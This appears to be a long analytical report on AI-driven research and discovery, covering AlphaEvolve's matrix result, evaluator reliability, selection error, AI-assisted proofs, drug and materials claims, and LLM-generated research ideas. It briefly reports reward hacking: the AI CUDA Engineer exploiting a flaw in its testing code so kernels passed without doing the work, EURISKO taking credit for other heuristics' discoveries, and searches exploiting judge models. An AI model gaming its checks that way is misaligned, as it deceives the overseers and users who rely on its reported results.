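Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of their system matter by removing or restricting one at a time while searching for faster ways to multiply matrices. In one version, the language model saw the same starting program every time, so it couldn't build on earlier attempts. The other versions left out the background information, used only a small language model, allowed changes to only one function, or stopped the model from improving its own instructions. All five did worse than the full system with the same compute. On a second problem, from geometry, results were also worse when the model couldn't build on earlier attempts or lacked the background information.

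This comparison is good evidence that the evolutionary part contributes something, and the ST5 team never made one like it. But Google DeepMind tested its own system on only two problems, with three runs of each version, and did not compare it with a strong rival method.

For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems, not including AlphaEvolve, on 16 problems in mathematics and programming. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit changed the value of a number. Edits that changed a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise its score.

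They also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust the numbers without changing the structure, with only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. So on these problems, most of the inventing happened earlier in the run, and the later part was mostly optimizing. Each run had only 100 rounds, so the pattern may differ in AlphaEvolve's longer runs.

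Other groups have built versions of the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, so the method doesn't seem to depend on anything only Google has.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices in 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that can include the square root of −1) in 48 multiplications instead of 49. The language model improved a program that searches for such methods, and that program found this one. The program starts from random numbers and adjusts them until they form a valid method. The evaluator ran each version of the program on several matrix sizes and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number.

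A successful version took 15 rounds of changes, including adding random noise to keep the search from getting stuck and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole or half values. The evaluator then rounded the numbers, which made the final method exact, and anyone can check it by multiplying out the terms. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known count for 14 matrix sizes but only matched it for 3×3 and 5×5. People chose the problem, the starting program and the score, so the human share is 3, as it is for FunSearch's cap sets.

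Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the saving compounds for large matrices. To multiply them, a program cuts each into a 4×4 grid of blocks, then multiplies the blocks by cutting them up in the same way. If a method uses m multiplications for 4×4 matrices, it uses mᵏ for matrices with n = 4ᵏ rows, which equals n to the power log₄ m. The exponent is 3 for the ordinary method (m = 64), about 2.807 for Strassen's (m = 49) and about 2.792 for the new one (m = 48). Matrices with 4,096 rows take six levels of cutting, and (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, so the new method uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

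However, this leaves out the additions. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) calculate that a version of the method takes about 10.84 × n^2.7925 operations for matrices with n rows. Strassen's original method takes about 7 × n^2.807. At 4,096 rows, the new method would take about 37% more operations if a program used it all the way down to single numbers. Dumas and colleagues cut the 10.84 to 7 by first converting the matrices into a different form. A programmer could also use the method only for the largest blocks, where multiplications take much more work than additions.

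Novikov and colleagues describe the result as the first improvement on Strassen's method "in this setting" for 56 years. The qualifier excludes some earlier methods that also beat Strassen's 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor had already reached 47, but only in its two-number arithmetic. As a footnote in the Novikov paper acknowledges, other methods with fewer than 49 existed for ordinary numbers, but they don't work recursively. They typically rely on a × b equalling b × a, which is true of numbers but not of blocks.

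Even the narrower claim is open to doubt, because Dumas and colleagues mention an earlier publication that announced a similar result. They also found, within weeks of Google's announcement, that the complex numbers were unnecessary. A change of coordinates turns AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only ordinary fractions and still takes 48 multiplications. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) has since given a more accurate version. The long wait after 1969 suggests that the problem was hard, but given the similar result, other researchers seem to have been close to solving it too.

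### Why results depend on the evaluator

If the language model writes nonsense and the evaluator rejects it, the only loss is some computer time, but if the evaluator accepts it, it becomes a parent for later candidates. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is a real improvement and that the evaluator wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. About ten failures then get through for every success, whereas a proof checker would let none through.

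In practice the problem is worse, because the mistakes aren't random. The search tends to find designs that the evaluator overrates and then produce more like them, as EURISKO did with loopholes in the Traveller rules.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, rank evaluators from most to least reliable:

| Evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Proof checkers and other formal verifiers | They cover few kinds of problem |
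| Tests, compilers and benchmarks that run the code | A program can pass and still be wrong |
| Other models acting as judges | They make mistakes, which the search can exploit |
| A model's opinion of its own work | It is the cheapest to get and the easiest to fool |

Chen and colleagues find that systems improve most when they use evaluators from the top of this ranking. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which have some of the strongest results, use the top two kinds. With judges, quality typically rises at first and then falls, as the search gets better at raising the judge's score than at doing the task. A model that grades its own answers is also likely to miss the mistakes it made in writing them, and training on those grades rewards the errors it is most confident about.

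In one experiment, models from three companies repeatedly criticized and revised their own answers. Over ten rounds, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round was enough to raise it again.

Chen and colleagues call the ranking a pattern they observed, not a measured law. Mathematics and programming have the best evaluators, but language models might do well at them anyway because they have seen a great deal of both in training. The experiment with self-criticism is stronger evidence because it changed only the checking and kept the same models.

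The ranking leaves out laboratory tests, which can be very reliable but slow. Cao and Yang (2026) point out in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that a biological hypothesis may need months of experiments and a drug candidate years of trials. A loop that waits months for each score can't run thousands of times.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Even when an evaluator has no flaws to exploit, picking the best of many noisy measurements can make a useless change look helpful. This is called selection error. Suppose an AI system tries 100 changes to a training method, none of which has any effect, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The system picks the change with the highest score. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, so the chosen change will look about 1.25 points better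 even though it does nothing.

Selection error grows with the number of candidates. The best of 10 useless changes will look about 0.8 points better, and the best of 10,000 about 1.9. The error also hides real gains. If one of the 100 changes truly helped by half a point, it would score highest only about 8% of the time. In a loop the error persists, because a lucky candidate stays in the store with its inflated score, and better candidates have to beat that score to replace it.

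The simplest remedy is to measure the best-scoring change again. The second measurement has its own random error, independent of the first, so a useless change will on average show no improvement. Another remedy is to repeat every measurement and take the average. With 25 runs of each change, the error shrinks to 0.1 points and the best of 100 useless changes looks only 0.25 points better, but this takes 25 times as much compute. Repeating the measurement for just the top ten is a reasonable compromise. These remedies are unnecessary for cap sets, because counting points involves no random error.

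Even without noise, a loop can also fit its designs too closely to one set of tests, which a held-out test can detect. FunSearch's second application was packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the search on examples they had generated, then tested the result on four standard sets of problems. On the set with the fewest items, the new rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.81% for the usual "best fit" rule. On the set with the most items, it used 2.47% more, compared with 4.94%. The gain therefore extended beyond the examples used in the search, and it was larger on problems bigger than any of those examples.

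Other results have not held up as well. Pelleriti and colleagues took solutions to programming-contest problems that had done well on public tests and scored them again on the contest's private tests. For two of the four systems, the solutions were overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained about 1,600 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost about 1,600 even though its public score had gone up. There were only 30 such comparisons, too few to show which system is better, but they do show that the score a system uses to improve its solutions can rise while its score on private tests falls.

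### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and evolve kernels for NVIDIA's chips. The company reported very large speed-ups, but people who tried the kernels soon found that some were no faster. The system had found a flaw in the testing code that let a kernel pass the correctness check without doing all of the work. Sakana acknowledged the problem and withdrew its speed-up claims.

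EURISKO had the same problem earlier, when one of its heuristics added its own name to other heuristics' discoveries. In Sakana's case, a separate test by people who had not built the first one exposed the flaw. More measurements would not have exposed it, because the kernels really did finish quickly every time, and neither would a held-out test that ran on the same faulty code. An implausibly large gain is a good reason to run a separate test before announcing anything.

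Another safeguard is to limit what the search can change. When Google engineers used AlphaEvolve on a kernel, for instance, they let it choose how to divide the calculation but not change the calculation itself. This removes one way of cheating but also rules out inventions that need a different calculation.

### What the loop cannot do

People decide which problems are worth working on. Novikov and colleagues explain that people define what AlphaEvolve should achieve and the system works out how. Most of its mathematical discoveries were on problems that two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested. They also advised on how to present the problems to the system. Customers using the commercial version have to provide working code and a way to measure success, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

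Setting up a problem for the machine can take a lot of work. Google DeepMind says it set up most of its mathematical experiments in a matter of hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the first results.

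A language model can easily produce a list of research questions, and some training systems already have a model set problems for itself. Chen and colleagues report that this works well when a program can check the answers. But the model tends to settle on the narrow range of problems that earns the highest reward, and people decided what to reward.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish two parts of choosing a question. The first is judging whether a proposed question is sound, which is another evaluation task and might improve with better evaluators. The second is coming up with possible questions and noticing when the current one is no longer worth answering. A better evaluator doesn't help with the second part, because it only scores answers to the question it was built for. For example, a loop could keep finding slightly better cap sets for years with nothing in its scores to show that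 mathematicians had lost interest in them.

Cao and Yang think the difficulty is greater for new concepts. Entropy, for example, became valuable through the theories and machines that later used it, and a test written beforehand could not have measured that value. Human science partly overcomes this problem because many researchers follow their curiosity, and some of the ideas they keep working on turn out to matter. Cao and Yang suggest that groups of AI systems could do something similar by keeping ideas that look useless. AlphaEvolve does this on a small scale by storing programs that are not the best overall, but it still ranks them by a score that people defined before the search began.

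## Discoveries in mathematics, medicine and materials

The strongest AI-generated discoveries outside AI research are in mathematics, partly because proofs are much quicker to check than drugs or materials. Even in mathematics, people disagree about how much of the work was new and how much AI contributed to it.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of which are still open. "Open" on the list means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, the model had found ten existing papers and no new proofs.

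Finding the papers was still useful because it saves mathematicians from working on problems that somebody has already solved, but it was faster research rather than invention. A similar doubt came up in January 2026, when OpenAI and the company Harmonic said their systems had solved an Erdős problem. TechSpot reports that some mathematicians thought the result resembled earlier human work.

Later claims were stronger. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, includes solutions to Erdős problems 146 and 180. The company chose ten problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. An unreleased model produced the arguments, and OpenAI's staff helped write them up and formalize them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000. The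 software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted failures as well as successes. In September 2026, its runs on 68 open Erdős problems, with a fixed budget for each, solved 2, or about 3%. If every attempt cost $2,000, the average cost per solution would be $68,000. That is still cheap for a new theorem, but it is 34 times the figure you would get by counting only the successful attempts.

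### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made a question about them one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed in the equations becomes infinite within a finite time. Clay accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that the flow always stays smooth. Statements C and D are that it can blow up, and in these a smooth outside force may push the fluid.

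On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its staff and an unreleased model reached it:

1. On September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, the staff set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. Some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
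2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up with no outside force.
3. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
4. The staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others.
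5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, needed another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite. The hard part is that several terms in the equations must grow enormously yet cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) on the problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the computing cost several million dollars.

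Much of the method came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had worked out how to build a blowup from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, but the total force was no longer smooth when they combined the layers. The agents completed the remaining step by keeping the total force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

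Another group was close. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They used several AI models and had a Lean-checked proof by August 22, before OpenAI's effort began. They also said they had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's lead was therefore probably short. But since both groups relied on AI, the short lead doesn't show how long mathematicians would have taken without it.

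Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. In its announcement, the company conceded that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. OpenAI has also said that an internal investigation confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but nobody outside the company can check this.

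Many mathematicians care more about whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, which the proof does not answer. Scientific American describes the force as an often-ignored part of Clay's problem. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup without any force. They had not yet released the numerical data that others need to check a key step.

### What the Lean check covers

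In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against the basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. A person still has to confirm that the statement in the Lean code is the one mathematicians meant to prove.

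The written paper can also differ from the Lean code, so the Lean check does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two for OpenAI's proof in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They found that the Lean version often puts stronger conditions on how fast certain quantities may change than the corresponding result in the paper. One example is the estimate in the paper's Lemma 8.6.

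The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code is unlikely to overturn the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but by a somewhat different argument from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters more to mathematicians who want to learn the method, because they will read the paper rather than the code. Clay said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" but that it would take its time over the review. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years before Clay considers it, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

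### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of 9%. The figure is imprecise because one group can contain several results and OpenAI left out those it considered minor.

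International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another claimed result is a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2, while the weak form is that none has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved this would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

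Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version. People have to check the other 58% by reading them, which takes much longer. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) found that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours. A wrong sign invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 others for problems ranging from faulty proofs to citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the real share with errors is probably higher, because nobody could have read more than a fraction so soon. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable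 and some to contain serious errors.

A Lean file may also cover only part of a group. For example, group 365 includes a manuscript about working out the inside of an object from measurements on a patch of its surface. The formal proof OpenAI lists for it, however, is of a different result, that in some cases the measurements fit more than one answer. This comes from the references in *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026), which also show that outsiders have begun to check and extend the release. Kontorovich has written a direct Lean proof of a weaker zeta result, with 11/12 in place of 7/8. Seth Douglas and Nidhal Mghirbi have used Lean to prove a further property of an object that OpenAI's model constructed.

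How much people contributed is less clear. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The exceptions include the zeta result, for which people also edited the text. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland regards the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model. Several mathematicians suspect that the model also chose some of the problems, because the problems are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, these results come closer to an AI system setting its own research questions than anything EURISKO or AlphaEvolve did.

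On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is half of another Millennium problem. Five outside physicists confirmed on November 10 that the Lean version proves the right statement, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s. On that view, the AI contributed sustained work on a problem that few people had the patience for.

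### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anybody to read. A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

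1. **Statement.** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined the wording.
2. **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got identical files.
3. **Match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. **Proof.** Several checkers, by different programmers in different languages, accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

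The fourth check guards against a flawed test like the one that misled Sakana AI. An error in the Riemann proof would go undetected only if every checker missed it.

People contributed more here than to the October manuscripts. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps. He warned that his summary of those steps "might make zero sense". Mathematicians can therefore rely on the result without yet being able to explain why it is true.

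### Halicin, rentosertib and an enzyme system

Medicine has nothing like Lean, so researchers have to test each proposal on cells, then animals, then people. The best-known early case is the antibiotic halicin, which Stokes and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*. They measured how well 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing and trained a neural network to predict this from a molecule's structure. They then used the network to rate about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates. In lab tests, 51 of the 99 it rated highest stopped *E. coli* from growing, compared with 2 of the 63 it rated lowest.

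Halicin stood out because its structure is unlike that of existing antibiotics. Other researchers had already investigated it as a diabetes treatment, so only its use against bacteria was new. It cured infections in mice, including one with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists every standard antibiotic. The comparison between high-rated and low-rated molecules is good evidence that the network had learned to predict antibacterial activity, but it does not show that halicin is safe or effective in people.

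Rentosertib has got further. The company Insilico Medicine used AI software to look for proteins involved in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and chose one called TNIK. A second program proposed molecules to block it. TNIK was already known from cancer research, so the new parts were the molecule and the use of TNIK as a target for this disease. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, report a 12-week trial in China that randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses.

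The trial mainly tested safety. Between 72% and 83% of the patients on the drug had some side effect or other medical problem, compared with 71% on the placebo. In a more striking secondary result, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

That difference of about 119 millilitres comes from 18 patients on the drug and 17 on the placebo. Its margin of error, roughly calculated from the published error ranges, is about 130 millilitres, so chance could explain it. The trial also tested three doses, and the highlighted one did best, which introduces some selection error. The result justifies a larger trial but doesn't yet show that the drug works.

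In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the question is what Claude added to those findings. This is harder to settle than the Erdős episode, where anyone could look up the ten papers, because only the group and Anthropic can trace unpublished findings. Buckmaster's complaint about his Codex drafts raises the same difficulty.

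### GNoME and the A-Lab

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that predicts new crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes a loop in which the system alters known crystals, for example by swapping one element for another, and a neural network predicts the energy of each new crystal. A slower calculation based on quantum physics then checks the most promising ones, and the network trains on the results. A crystal counts as stable if it has less energy than any mixture of known compounds it could break down into. The share of proposals that proved stable rose from under 6% to over 80% as training went on, so each round made the next one more productive.

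GNoME produced about 380,000 candidates for stable crystals, compared with about 48,000 known before. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of its predicted structures. But a crystal that is calculated to be stable, as these were, may be impossible to make or have no use. The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the candidates were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements that would rule out most uses. Google DeepMind stood by its claims in response and pointed to the structures that other laboratories had made.

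The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make predicted materials. Software chose recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and another program identified the product from how it scattered X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reports that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

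*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. There were two main problems. The program that identified the products often fitted the data badly, and the predictions assumed that each element has its own fixed places in the crystal, whereas in real materials similar elements often share places at random. Many of the "new" compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

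Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, acknowledged that a human expert would have analysed the X-ray data better. He maintained that the laboratory had made its target materials and that the project was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots seem to have mixed, heated and measured samples by themselves for 17 days, which is useful laboratory work. The claim of 41 new materials is much weaker, because it rests on the automated X-ray analysis, which the critics found to be the least reliable part of the system.

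### Comparing the cases

The table runs roughly from the strongest evaluator to the weakest, and the human share is out of 3, as before.

| Case | Evaluator | Human share | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Several independent proof checkers | 3 | Nobody yet understands the whole proof |
| Navier–Stokes | Lean, with a written paper that doesn't match | 2, with heavy steering | How much came from other people's work |
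| 722 manuscripts | Lean for about 42% of main results | 2, or 1 if the model chose the problem | Errors in the rest |
| Rentosertib | Randomized trial | 3, or 2 if the software chose the target | Too few patients |
| Halicin | Tests on bacteria and mice | 3 | No evidence in people |
| GNoME | Physics calculation | 3 | Whether the crystals are useful or possible to make |
| A-Lab | Automated X-ray analysis | 3 | Whether any material was new |

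In the Navier–Stokes case, people chose the problem and the test but let the agents consider almost any argument. A reliable evaluator made this practical, whereas chemists must be more selective about what a system proposes because every test requires a furnace or an animal. If this explains the difference, the human share of the work should fall first in fields where results are easy to check. But Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann proof himself despite having the best evaluator available, so easy checking doesn't necessarily reduce the human share.

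### How such results could reach AI

New materials could lead to faster chips or cheaper electricity for data centres. Google DeepMind said that GNoME's candidates included 52,000 layered compounds similar to graphene, which might be useful in electronics, and 528 possible materials for lithium batteries. Before any of these materials could affect AI, somebody would have to make it, measure its properties and fit it into a manufacturing process, which usually takes many years. There is no well-documented case of an AI-discovered material being used in the chips that train AI models or in their power supply.

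A mathematical result could lead to a faster algorithm. The most relevant claim, also announced on October 26, is OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic problem must grow exponentially with the problem's size. If the disproof holds, faster methods may exist for many related problems. But an algorithm that is faster in theory can be slower at every problem size people use, as the extra additions in AlphaEvolve's matrix method illustrate. The Navier–Stokes result is even further from use, because real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed.

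There is more evidence that checked proofs can help train AI models. TechSpot says their attraction is that they give a hard pass-fail signal. A model attempts many proofs, the checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way on millions of problems in Lean. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, has since reported a large-scale test of formal proof search on open problems.

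OpenAI has not said whether it will train models on its 722 manuscripts or their Lean versions. Training on them would probably improve a model's proofs, but most AI research consists of experiments with noisy results, which a proof checker cannot score. The clearest case of one result helping with the next is in mathematics, where OpenAI's staff gave the agents the Euler solution and the agents used it to work on Navier–Stokes.

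## Research ideas from language models, reviewed and tried

No program can reliably score a research idea before somebody has tried it. Testing an idea in AI research can take weeks and a lot of compute, so researchers have to choose which ideas to try before they have any results. If language models can't make that choice well, people will have to keep making it, however fast the models do the rest of the work.

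### Are the ideas new?

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from experts in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 language-processing researchers $300 each to write up one idea within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for the best five. All the ideas were about better ways to prompt a language model, for example to make it more accurate or less biased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of the seven topics given to the experts. A program then removed near-duplicates, expanded the rest into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament. A language model rewrote every proposal, including the experts', in the same style, and 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from the model.

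The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but chance could explain both differences. When one of the researchers picked the best AI ideas instead of relying on the model's ranking, the overall score rose from 4.85 to 5.34.

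The experts probably did not contribute their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. Asking the model for more ideas mostly produced repeats, and only about 200 of every 4,000 were distinct.

Reviewers spent about half an hour on each review, which left little time to look for earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was copied and to look for the originals. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from a scaled-down version of Si's program, four proposals that Si's team had published as examples, and ten papers from the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

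In 12 of the 50 documents (24%), the experts found that the method matched one or two earlier papers or took a large part from two or three, without credit. Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the earlier papers' authors. The share rises to 36% if it includes cases they could not confirm because the authors didn't reply. Only two documents seemed completely original. Si's program has its own check for copying, but it removes only about 1% of proposals.

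The experts looked only at AI-written documents, so nobody knows how many human proposals would fail the same search. It is also unclear whether the model was repeating papers from its training or had arrived at the same methods independently. Independent discovery would make the methods P-creative in Boden's terms, but they would still add nothing to the field.

### After 100 hours of work

A new idea may still not work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea from the earlier study, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the test data, but not the central method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

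| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their initial lead, as their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. They ended up with lower scores, but with only 19 human and 24 AI projects, that difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

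Much of the change came from reviewers seeing the experiments and their results. Those who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, whereas those who read the finished paper could see that it barely beat a simple alternative, or that the experiments had left out an obvious comparison. For six of the AI ideas, the researchers also replaced the proposed ratings by experts or native speakers with automatic ones to save time and money, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion. Luck may also have contributed, because the AI ideas in this experiment had started with higher scores than AI ideas in general. By a rough calculation, that could account for at most a little over a quarter of their overall drop.

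Scores given before the experiments poorly predicted scores given afterwards, for both human and AI ideas. The AI ideas that had sounded most exciting tended to become the less exciting papers. Even experienced researchers, then, can't reliably identify the best ideas from written proposals, so it would be unfair to expect a model to do it perfectly.

### Can models pick which ideas to try?

In the 2024 study, Si and his co-authors also tested models as judges. They took the ideas that reviewers had rated in the top and bottom quarters and asked each model to sort them. Guessing would get 50% right. The best model got 53.3%, and the reviewing component of the AI Scientist got 43.3%. Human reviewers, sorting by the same method, agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time.

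Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested newer models on the narrower question of whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They took papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately, and discarded those on which reviewers disagreed or gave middling scores. They then had a model extract each remaining paper's plan without its results. This gave 1,099 proposals, 458 weak and 641 sound.

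The twelve models approved 92% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74% of the weak ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, average approval rates fell to 20% for weak proposals and 36% for sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

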